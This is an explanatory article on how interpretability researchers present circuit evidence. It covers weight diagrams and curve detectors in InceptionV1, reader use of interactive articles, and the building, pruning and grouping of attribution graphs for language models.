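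A more compact view of the same array combines all the input weights at each grid position into a single feature picture. For a neuron that detects cars, the upper positions show windows and the lower ones show wheels. This doesn't work where one position responds to several very different things, since one picture can't represent them all.

### Skipping layers and merging channels

Sometimes the informative connection isn't between adjacent layers. InceptionV1 has bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels (neurons, in this context) into a few to save computation, and the neurons there often mix several concepts. Voss and colleagues skip these layers by multiplying the weights on either side. If W₁ contains the weights from layer A to layer B, and W₂ those from B to C, the expanded weights from A to C are

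W₂W₁.

This would be exact if InceptionV1 did not apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, after each layer.

Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than direct weights. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects black and white in the centre of its field of view. Its strongest inputs are five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, and a diagram of those connections looks complicated. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that, together, the connections test for the absence of colour in the centre.

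Multiplying can also make a real connection disappear. Boundary detectors respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, whichever side the detail is on. Suppose that a fine-detail neuron two layers back excites a detector for one arrangement with weight +1 and inhibits a detector for the opposite arrangement with weight −1. If the boundary detector adds the outputs of those two, the expanded weight is

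(+1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0,

and the diagram shows no connection. But when the fine-detail neuron fires with strength 1, the first detector outputs 1, and the ReLU keeps the second at 0 instead of −1. The boundary detector therefore receives 1. Voss and colleagues found a case like this in InceptionV1 and drew the direct and expanded versions one above the other so that readers can see the influence vanish. One remedy they mention is to measure the effect on a particular image, which gives up the advantage of describing every input at once.

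A layer may also have too many channels to draw. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns. With three patterns, an author can show all of a neuron's input weights in one small image by colouring the patterns red, green and blue. Voss and colleagues used two patterns to explain much of the behaviour of six neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. One pattern groups inputs that detect fine detail, and the other groups inputs that detect smooth areas. The article also lists the five neurons that contribute most to each pattern and how much each contributes, from 0.93 down to 0.55 for fine detail. Readers can therefore see what the merged picture contains, which they can't do with the boxes in the indirect object figure.

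The patterns can be hard to interpret. For a boundary detector, the basic method combines both arrangements of detail and smoothness into one pattern. Each neuron also gets its own set of patterns, so diagrams of different neurons don't join into a larger picture unless the author converts the patterns back into neurons.

### Ten curve detectors and one explanation

The thread's most detailed example is a family of ten curve detectors in one early layer. Cammarata and colleagues chose them partly because curves are easy to draw for experiments, and partly because the layer is close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels. They had to establish that the neurons detect curves before explaining how the network builds them, and *Curve Detectors* covers that first step.

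Many of the photographs that most excite one of the ten, neuron 3b:379, show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. The article checks this by multiplying the activity of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379, which gives that neuron's contribution to the response. Pictures of these contributions show that 3b:379 was responding to the curves in the photographs.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. His labels matched the responses well, and the strongest responses came almost entirely from curves. But strong responses are rare, and when he and his coauthors weighted each response by how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total activity. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata missed, because the contribution pictures revealed curves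 in many of those images. That evidence is weaker than the hand labels, since the pictures are built from earlier neurons, some of which detect curves themselves.

The researchers rotated photographs and recorded the responses of all ten neurons to show that they form a family. As an image turned, one neuron's response faded and the next one's rose. They conclude that the family covers every orientation, but their circular plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They explain that other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help to fill the gaps. A schematic with one box labelled "curve detectors, all orientations" would not have shown these gaps. Further tests with drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average, but barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a response by several standard deviations.

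The weight diagrams show how the network builds the curve detectors, mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues drew the 5 × 5 grid that connects a simple curve detector to a full one with the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one detects pieces of curve all along the arc. If the simple detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The grids show expanded weights, which skip a bottleneck and ignore one ReLU.

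From one curve detector to the next, the grid of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. Because of this property, called equivariance, one diagram can stand for ten neurons. Many of the neurons that feed the curve detectors also come in rotated copies. Rohin Shah, who summarised the thread for the Alignment Newsletter, puts the whole circuit at around 50,000 parameters and estimates that equivariance reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. The remaining account is short. Edge detectors feed detectors for rough lines, which feed detectors for lines and simple curves, and those feed the full curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape that the later neuron detects.

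This merging is better supported than the classes in the indirect object figure, where heads in the same box can behave quite differently. The article includes the rule that turns one neuron's weights into another's, and readers can compare the grids to see how well it holds.

### Rebuilding the neurons by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests its account by building curve detectors from scratch. Olah set the weights of an artificial network to match the account, without looking at the original's weights. In his slides, he describes the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program to fill in the weights.

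*Curve Circuits* compares how the natural and artificial networks respond to drawn curves, and reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Shah notes an important difference: the artificial version, unlike the original, is not robust to colours and textures. Nanda, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, adds that the researchers also put the hand-coded neurons into the circuit and compared its performance. He calls the curve work "a gold standard" for interpretability.

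The rebuild tests the explanation more directly than an ablation does, because researchers must specify every weight to build a replacement. The result also gives an idea of what the short account leaves out. In terms of Gauderis and colleagues' description-length formula, the Python program is a brief explanation, and the original's robustness to colour and texture is part of the correction it still needs.

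Similar responses show only that the copy behaves like the original. Researchers can edit the original to find out how it works. When Olah's team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from another circuit, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right. The weight diagrams for curves also support the account, since they show the natural weights arranged as it describes. But the diagrams show only the large weights, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller ones.

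### What the authors choose to show

Readers of these articles can inspect far more evidence than a static figure can hold, but only about neurons that the researchers studied. In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. The curve detectors are in those early layers, and the researchers picked them because they were easy to experiment on. Success with curve detectors is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical neuron deeper in the network.

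The clickable overview partly addresses this, because readers who suspect that the examples were chosen to look good can open another neuron in the first five layers and look at its connections. But they will see only the strongest connections, and that neuron won't have had the months of testing that the curve detectors had. Cammarata and colleagues first expected to spend a week on the curve family. They argue that the months they spent aren't a fair guide to the effort of understanding a whole network, because the basic function of a family is usually clear at a glance.

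A quick look can also be misleading. One neuron in the next layer seemed to detect upward curves but also responded, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. Dataset photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The article uses this neuron as an example of how subjective labels can be, since both descriptions fit it to some extent. A weight diagram would show the neuron as a picture, which readers would have to interpret themselves.

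The format also depends on the kind of model. Feature visualization works because the inputs are images, and the weight grids are easy to read because their positions correspond to positions in an image. In a curve detector, for example, the positive weights form the shape of the curve it detects. Few other networks have weights that resemble what they compute.

### How many readers open the evidence

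Most of what researchers know about how readers use interactive figures comes from journalism. Gregor Aisch measured how many readers clicked on a prominent button in a couple of *New York Times* graphics from 2015, and 85% didn't. This led to the widely repeated claim that 85% of visitors to the *Times* website ignore interactive graphics. Aisch corrected the claim in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*, since readers who didn't click may still have read the graphic. Archie Tse, another graphics editor at the *Times*, said in a talk quoted by The Mario Blog that the paper was making fewer interactive graphics because "Readers just want to scroll."

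*Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) gives more detailed figures. Conlen published three interactive articles with colleagues and students, recorded what tens of thousands of visitors did, and released the logs. The table shows results for readers on desktop computers.

| Article | What readers did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Musical rhythm | Played a beat on the page | 85% |
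| Dimensionality reduction | Opened details of another algorithm | 59% of those who reached the end |
| Dimensionality reduction | Opened those details, then explored the plot | about 15% |
| Tuning a guitar | Tuned all six strings | 23% |
| Tuning a guitar | Played an example of beat frequencies | 14% |
| Tuning a guitar | Adjusted that example | 2% |

Readers mostly used the central features of an article and skipped the finer ones. The 85% for the rhythm article is probably slightly too high, because moving the mouse over a graphic was enough to start the sound. People on phones interacted less in all three articles, and only 6% of them tuned the whole guitar, for example.

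None of these articles is about a neural circuit, and people who choose to read about InceptionV1 are probably more motivated than the average visitor. The closest match is the article on dimensionality reduction, a technique for plotting complicated data in two dimensions. Among its desktop readers who reached the end, 41% never opened the details of the other algorithms. The equivalent details in a circuit article might be evidence that a label is wrong or connections that the main figure leaves out. An author who puts an important limitation behind a click should expect many readers to miss it.

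The minority of readers who do click can still help by finding errors. When Aisch's team added pop-up details to a graphic of European election results, readers checked the numbers and reported enough mistakes to force a record number of corrections. Aisch believes nobody would have found the errors otherwise. He advises keeping essential information visible and using interaction for everything else, which would also suit circuit diagrams.

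Whether interaction helps people understand is less certain. Fred Hohman, who co-wrote a 2020 review of interactive articles with Conlen, told Storybench that the techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". But Conlen acknowledges that few studies have measured how well interactive articles work and that large publishers rarely share their data.

### The cost of an article and Distill's hiatus

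Interactive figures take a lot of work because authors usually have to design and program each one separately. Conlen created the Idyll language to make this easier. Even so, in articles he built as test cases, only about 15% of the code for a single version was text, and the rest controlled figures and layout.

*Distill* had tried to encourage interactive articles by giving them the status of journal publications. On 2 July 2021 its editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. In Distill (2021), they explain that they no longer believed in this plan, because institutions open to unusual formats would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal. They thought the main obstacle was the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required.

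The volunteer editors had supplied much of that effort themselves. On some early articles they spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams and writing, about as long as it would take them to write a short article. They also had to decide whether to accept articles by authors they had coached. Critics objected when the journal published articles by its own editors. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews slowed. The editors recommended that authors publish on their own websites instead, using *Distill*'s free template. Existing threads could continue to add articles during the hiatus.

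In this explanation, the articles themselves were not at fault, and the editors remained proud of them. A similar article about a circuit would need time and skill set aside specifically for its figures. An author who lacks these might do better to publish a static diagram with the data and code behind it.

### Example texts in place of pictures

Olah later worked at Anthropic, where Nanda joined him on what AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, calls the Transformer Circuits agenda. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applied *Distill*'s style and some of its methods to language models, in long web articles with figures that readers can explore. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues used a method much like expanded weights, multiplying matrices to connect input tokens directly to output logits in very small transformers. Both ends of these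 connections are words or parts of words, so readers can understand them without pictures, as they can the first layer of an image model.

Features in the middle of a language model need labels, but feature visualization is hard to apply to them. With images, researchers can adjust pixel values gradually until a feature responds strongly. They can't do this with text because it is made of discrete tokens, so they instead collect texts that activate the feature and mark the tokens where it is active.

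A typical page on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features of language models, covers one feature of a 27-billion-parameter Google model. The page draws on about 238,000 prompts and lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. Another language model writes the label, and for this feature it rejected "drawing arcs for wheels or spirals" as too specific. The listed tokens don't make the right label clear, since the feature raises the logits of "Ivan" and "oxalic" and lowers those of "ring" and "radial".

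Replacing pictures with texts also changes the kind of evidence readers get. Olah and colleagues point out that a feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the picture is there to make the neuron fire more. Dataset examples show only what tends to be present when it fires. The photographs that most activated neuron 3b:379 were often of clocks, and a label based on them alone could have been wrong. A label based on a language feature's top texts could be wrong in the same way, and readers have no picture to check it against.

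## Pruning an attribution graph to a readable size

Ameisen and colleagues introduce attribution graphs using an invented acronym as an example. Their 18-layer test model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and their diagram traces this answer to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The full graph is much too large to draw because on the order of a hundred features are active at every token position. To make it readable, the researchers replace one part of the model, hold another part fixed and then prune most of the resulting graph.

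### Replacing the MLPs

Because MLP neurons often mix several concepts, Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a second network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature contributes to the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP at layer n is

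W(1→n) a₁ + W(2→n) a₂ + … + W(n→n) aₙ,

where W(k→n) contains what the features at layer k write to layer n. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions and penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. The largest transcoder for the test model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active, and its reconstruction error is about twice as high (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

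The replacement model is the original model with these features in place of its MLPs. For the test model, the largest replacement model gives the same top token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The researchers made the prompts moderately hard by keeping only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up across layers because each layer's error changes the input to the next.

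The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly.

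The local replacement model is guaranteed to match the original model, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with useless features would match too, because the corrections would make up for its errors. The researchers compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve at one point, which can be exact at that point and inaccurate elsewhere.

### From activations to edges

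The graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, candidate output tokens and error nodes. An error node stands for the correction at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't show where the correction comes from.

Each edge's value is the source's activation times a weight. The weight sums every direct route from what the source writes to what the target reads, through the residual stream or attention heads. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target. With attention and normalisation fixed, these contributions add up exactly to the target's input, and a target feature is active if that input exceeds its threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders to get such linear edges. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer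 features, error nodes and a pruning method based on the whole graph.

Error nodes can make a graph useless. In one example, a user disguises a request for malware with scrambled letters and odd capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so readers can't trace what triggered the refusal. Such text is unlike the transcoder's training data, but the problem also affects more typical prompts. In a joint replication introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report that error nodes block the important circuits in many cases.

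### Ranking nodes by influence

Pruning keeps the nodes that most affect the output, directly or through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give the algorithm in pseudocode:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the inputs to each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A(t, s) is the share of t's input that comes from s.
3. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it.
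4. Read each node's influence on the output from B. If there are several candidate output tokens, weight them by their probabilities.
5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top for as long as their running total is at most a set fraction of the sum, 0.8 by default.
6. Normalise the smaller graph again, score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the strongest edges until they make up 98% of the total.

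To see what pruning can remove, suppose the output L gets 0.7 of its input from feature F3, 0.2 from F2 and 0.1 directly from the token E2. F3 gets 0.9 of its input from F1 and 0.1 from F2. F1 gets all of its input from the token E1, and F2 gets all of its from E2.

| Node | Influence on L | Running total as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| F3 | 0.7 = 0.70 | 27% |
| F1 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 51% |
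| E1 | 1 × 0.63 = 0.63 | 75% |
| E2 | 0.1 + 1 × 0.27 = 0.37 | 90% |
| F2 | 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.27 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the pseudocode keeps F3, F1 and E1. The figure then shows a single chain, E1 → F1 → F3 → L, although 37% of the influence on L began at E2. The second normalisation also raises F3's share of L's input from 70% to 100%, so the pruned graph shows no sign of a second route.

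In this example, a threshold of 0.8 keeps only 63% of the influence, not 80%. A path counts once for every node on it, so the five influences add up to 2.60, and one long chain can use up most of what the threshold allows. Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds correspond only very roughly to the share of influence lost, and they call the choice of thresholds arbitrary.

Small differences between programs can change the figure. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that implements the algorithm. According to its documentation on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, the library keeps nodes whose cumulative influence is at or above the threshold, whereas the pseudocode keeps those at or below it. This presumably means that the library adds nodes until their combined influence reaches 80%. In the example, that would bring back E2,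 raising the total from 75% to 90%.

Working code must exempt at least the output from pruning, because the output has no influence on itself and would otherwise rank last. It might also exempt the input tokens, but neither the documentation nor the pseudocode mentions this. Exempting them would bring back E2 in the example, but F2 would still be missing, so E2 would have only its direct edge of 0.1 and appear much less important than it is. An author can check for this by comparing each token's influence before and after pruning.

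Taking absolute values has a drawback too. If a node receives +5 from one source and −5 from another, each counts as half of its input, even though they cancel out. Pruning can then keep both and remove a smaller input that determines the result. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but that would ignore inhibition altogether.

Some evidence supports ranking nodes by influence. On 20 prompts, the same researchers ablated each feature and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation. Because the test ablated features one at a time, it doesn't establish that the features left after pruning are enough to explain the prediction.

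### What pruning costs

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a graph leaves out with two scores. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens in the graph rather than from errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens without passing through an error.

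After pruning, omitted nodes count as errors in both scores. The joint replication does this by adding the output of each removed node to the error node at the same layer and position. In the small example, what remains supplies 70% of L's input, 90% of F3's and all of F1's. With weights of 1 for the output, 0.7 for F3 and 0.63 for F1, the completeness score is

(1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 1) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.63) = 0.84.

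The replacement score is only 0.63 because that is the influence of the one token still connected to the output. The higher score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly present, even if the path back to the tokens is broken.

The next table shows the trade-off for another acronym prompt, which the test model completes correctly.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
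|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. The last cut removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The table shows no obvious place to stop pruning. In general, the default settings reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while completeness falls by around 20%.

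Even 55 nodes are more than most readers will study, so authors usually select some of them and merge those into labelled supernodes. The completeness score describes the graph before this step. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score their final diagrams, because these often omit features that are necessary but dull, such as one indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. A caption that gives a score of 0.70 beside a ten-box diagram should therefore state that the score is for the larger graph.

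Captions should also give both thresholds. The default for edges is 0.98 in the library's documentation, but Hanna and colleagues use 0.95 in their worked example. Longer prompts have more active features, so they bring additional limits. By default, the library includes at most 7,500 features before pruning. When Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, it limited prompts to 64 tokens. It also added a button to spread out graphs of more than 16 tokens, which were becoming cluttered.

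Researchers can also get a smaller graph, which needs less pruning, by training a transcoder with fewer active features. The joint replication compared the two approaches on GPT-2 and found that combining them works best. It recommends training a transcoder with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

The same experiments showed that a replacement model that matches the original model's predictions more closely doesn't always produce a better graph, so the graph itself also needs to be scored. Further training reduced the KL divergence between one replacement model's output probabilities and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

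### Why shorter paths can misstate the mechanism

Cross-layer transcoders produce simpler graphs than per-layer ones. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Much of the difference comes from amplification. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information used in later layers. Per-layer transcoders use a new feature for this at each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in layer 1.

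Shorter paths are also less likely to break. If a per-layer transcoder lacks a feature for one step of the chain, readers can't trace the path back past that step. On a prompt that the test model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer and per-layer graphs had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The larger gap in replacement scores is unsurprising because losses multiply along a path. If the graph accounts for 80% of the input at every step, a two-step path retains 64% of the influence and a four-step path only 41%.

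But the original model may really take the extra steps that the per-layer graph shows. In that graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, then features for the city and the country strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. A cross-layer feature can write directly to a late layer what the original model builds up gradually, and training rewards it for producing the right output, whatever steps the original took. If the features do strengthen each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph shows the wrong mechanism despite its better replacement score.

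The joint replication describes a similar problem with addition. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations like those of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show features that act as entries in a lookup table, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not for preserving its geometry. Their features can therefore give the right sum for every prompt without showing the structure that connects the prompts.

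Comparing the two kinds of graph takes little extra work for an author who already has both transcoders, and the open-source library supports both. If a step appears only in the per-layer graph, the author shouldn't caption the shorter path in the cross-layer graph as the model's own sequence of steps without testing it on the original model. Training the transcoders takes much longer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for a model with two billion parameters takes about 210 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. The replication found per-layer transcoders worse on the whole, though not dramatically, so a per-layer graph alone can still be useful.

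### What no threshold restores

Raising the pruning threshold can only bring back nodes that were in the full graph. The largest omission from that graph is an explanation of why each attention head attends where it does, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run. The graph does include the information that the heads moved.

For some prompts, an attribution graph leaves out most of what a reader wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for "Sally" to features for saying "Sally", and to the output. These edges show, in effect, that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that it chose the word because "Sally" followed the previous "Aunt". Earlier research on induction heads had explained this kind of pattern, and Ameisen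 and colleagues acknowledge that their method might count as a step backwards here.

The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated by hand, found three features that are active on correct answers, and confirmed with steering tests that these features matter.

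Neither graph score detects this problem, because both measure how well the graph accounts for its own edges once attention is fixed. A graph could have a completeness score of 1 and still omit the decisive step. Readers can also easily overlook the problem in a successful diagram. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output, so a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores it. The researchers suspect that the word works mainly by changing where the model attends.

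Attribution graphs also leave out features whose inactivity affects the model's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts switch off "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. But the graph includes only active features, so it omits both the "can't answer" features and their inhibition.

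Researchers can add inactive features by hand if they suspect which ones matter. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This method requires guessing what to compare, whereas an ordinary attribution graph requires only a prompt. The joint replication still lists the search for important suppressive edges as an open problem. A diagram explaining why a model answered one prompt may therefore need a second panel showing a prompt it declined to answer.

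### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention four months after the original paper. A head's attention score compares a query from the position doing the attending with a key from the position it may attend to. If the query position has features uᵢ with activations aᵢ, and the key position has features vⱼ with activations bⱼ, the score is

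Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors,

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, so that a reader can go from an edge to the heads behind it and from each head to the pairs that directed its attention.

A transcoder-based edge can pass through several attention layers in sequence, and the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer of the residual stream. This limits each edge to one layer of heads, so the graphs explain attention better. They get these features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the stream as a sum of a few active features. However, edges through the MLPs, which transcoders handled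 well, are no longer linear, so those parts of the graph may be harder to interpret or hold only very close to the prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one set of heads first copies information about "Aunt" onto the first "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they respond to names, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the key-side features for names of aunts and uncles in these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend more to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for choosing an option. It remains unclear how the model computes those features from "1945" and the question, because error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

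Sometimes the attention heads that carry an edge matter more than the features at its ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph leads back to fairly general features on the word "banana", and the differences between these features don't explain the two answers. Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carry the edges. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't, and they write different information. The original graphs lost this distinction because they added all the heads together in a single edge.

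These additions make the graph larger again. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, a single head involves 10,000 feature pairs. A head's attention shares across all positions also add up to 1, so it may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. The method doesn't yet find such cases automatically.

Two later papers reduce how much a reader has to look at. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the comparison between queries and keys into a small number of interpretable parts, each covering a few dimensions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Across ten pruned graphs, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the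 attention-related effects than in the ordinary model. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model and may not hold for the original GPT-2.

Attention can also have its own nodes. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace attention layers with Lorsa, much as transcoders replace MLPs. Lorsa has thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. They designed it for cases where several of the original heads share one function, so examining each head separately would be misleading.

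A team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that anyone can generate attribution graphs of this kind on Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The viewer draws attention nodes as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle opens a panel that lists the features and pairs of features that most affected where that node attended, information the first "Aunt Sally" graph lacked.

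A screenshot of the graph includes the triangles but may leave out the panel, and many readers of an interactive version won't click on the triangles. If the explanation depends on why the model attends to a particular position, the author should write the most important pair of features beside the triangle.

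## Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, according to Ameisen and colleagues. At one minute per node, reading the example texts for 300 nodes would take five hours, not counting the time needed to follow the edges.

Many nodes in an attribution graph play nearly the same role, so researchers merge them into supernodes, which appear as labelled boxes in the published diagram. They usually group the nodes by hand, which takes time and depends on their judgement.

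### Three features for "Digital"

The model completes the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters on this prompt. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues draw them as one box.

Similar decisions produce the rest of the diagram. The "Digital" box leads to a box labelled "say D_", where the underscore stands for any letter. Its features promote answers with D in the right place. "Analytics" leads to "say _A", and both words feed into "say DA_". "Group" has its own path, and the paths meet at "say DAG". Two more boxes represent being inside an acronym and the N already in the prompt. Each group of features also has a direct arrow to the output, for effects that travel through attention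 heads without passing through another MLP feature.

The capital letters are also a simplification, because the model marks capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token and actually predicts the token "dag".

### What the features in a box share

Ameisen and colleagues group features into a supernode when they are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output or have similar edges. They choose among these criteria based on the claim they want to make. For example, the features in "Digital" respond to the same word and feed the same later nodes, while those in "say D_" are grouped because they promote similar outputs.

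Different claims can require different groupings. The same model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One box in the diagram of this completion combines features that respond to "Michael", an early feature for the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and features that respond to Jordan and to unrelated things. This grouping is reasonable for the claim that the name leads to basketball. It would be useless in a figure about how the model combines a first name with a surname, because that whole process takes place inside the box.

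Whatever the claim, the nodes in a supernode should promote each other, and their effects on later nodes should have the same sign. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their outputs or their connections, but no single method produced every kind of group their claims needed.

Grouping is needed partly because large transcoders tend to split one concept into many narrow features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. A box labelled "say during" would therefore describe something that no single feature represents. It would also be hard to reuse, because another prompt might activate a different subset of the "during" features.

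### Calculating the arrows between boxes

Once the boxes exist, the many edges between their members have to become single arrows. If s is the source box and t is the target box, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the arrow from s to t as

E(s → t) = [Σₙ f(n) · Σₘ A′(n, m)] / Σₙ f(n),

where n runs over the nodes in t and m over the nodes in s. They write f as "frac_external". Going by the names and by the pruning code, A′(n, m) is the share of n's input that comes from m, and f(n) is the share of n's input that comes from outside its own box.

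Suppose the target box contains two features, P and Q, and the source is the "Digital" box with its three features. The numbers here are invented.

| Source of input | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| The three "Digital" features | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2 |
| The other feature in the same box | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Share from outside the box, f | 1 | 0.5 |

The arrow from "Digital" is then

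(1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.47.

A plain average of 0.6 and 0.2 would be 0.40. The formula gives Q half the weight of P because half of Q's input comes from P, a connection that is hidden once both are in one box. The result depends on how the code computes A′. If it drops the edges inside the box before turning inputs into shares, Q's share from "Digital" becomes 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and the arrow becomes 0.53. Authors who print values on their arrows should say which version they used.

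The formula sums over the source features but averages over the target features. If the author adds a fourth "Digital" feature to its box, the outgoing arrow gets thicker, as long as the shares are positive. Adding a weakly connected feature to the target box makes the same arrow thinner. The thickness of an arrow therefore depends partly on how many features the author collected.

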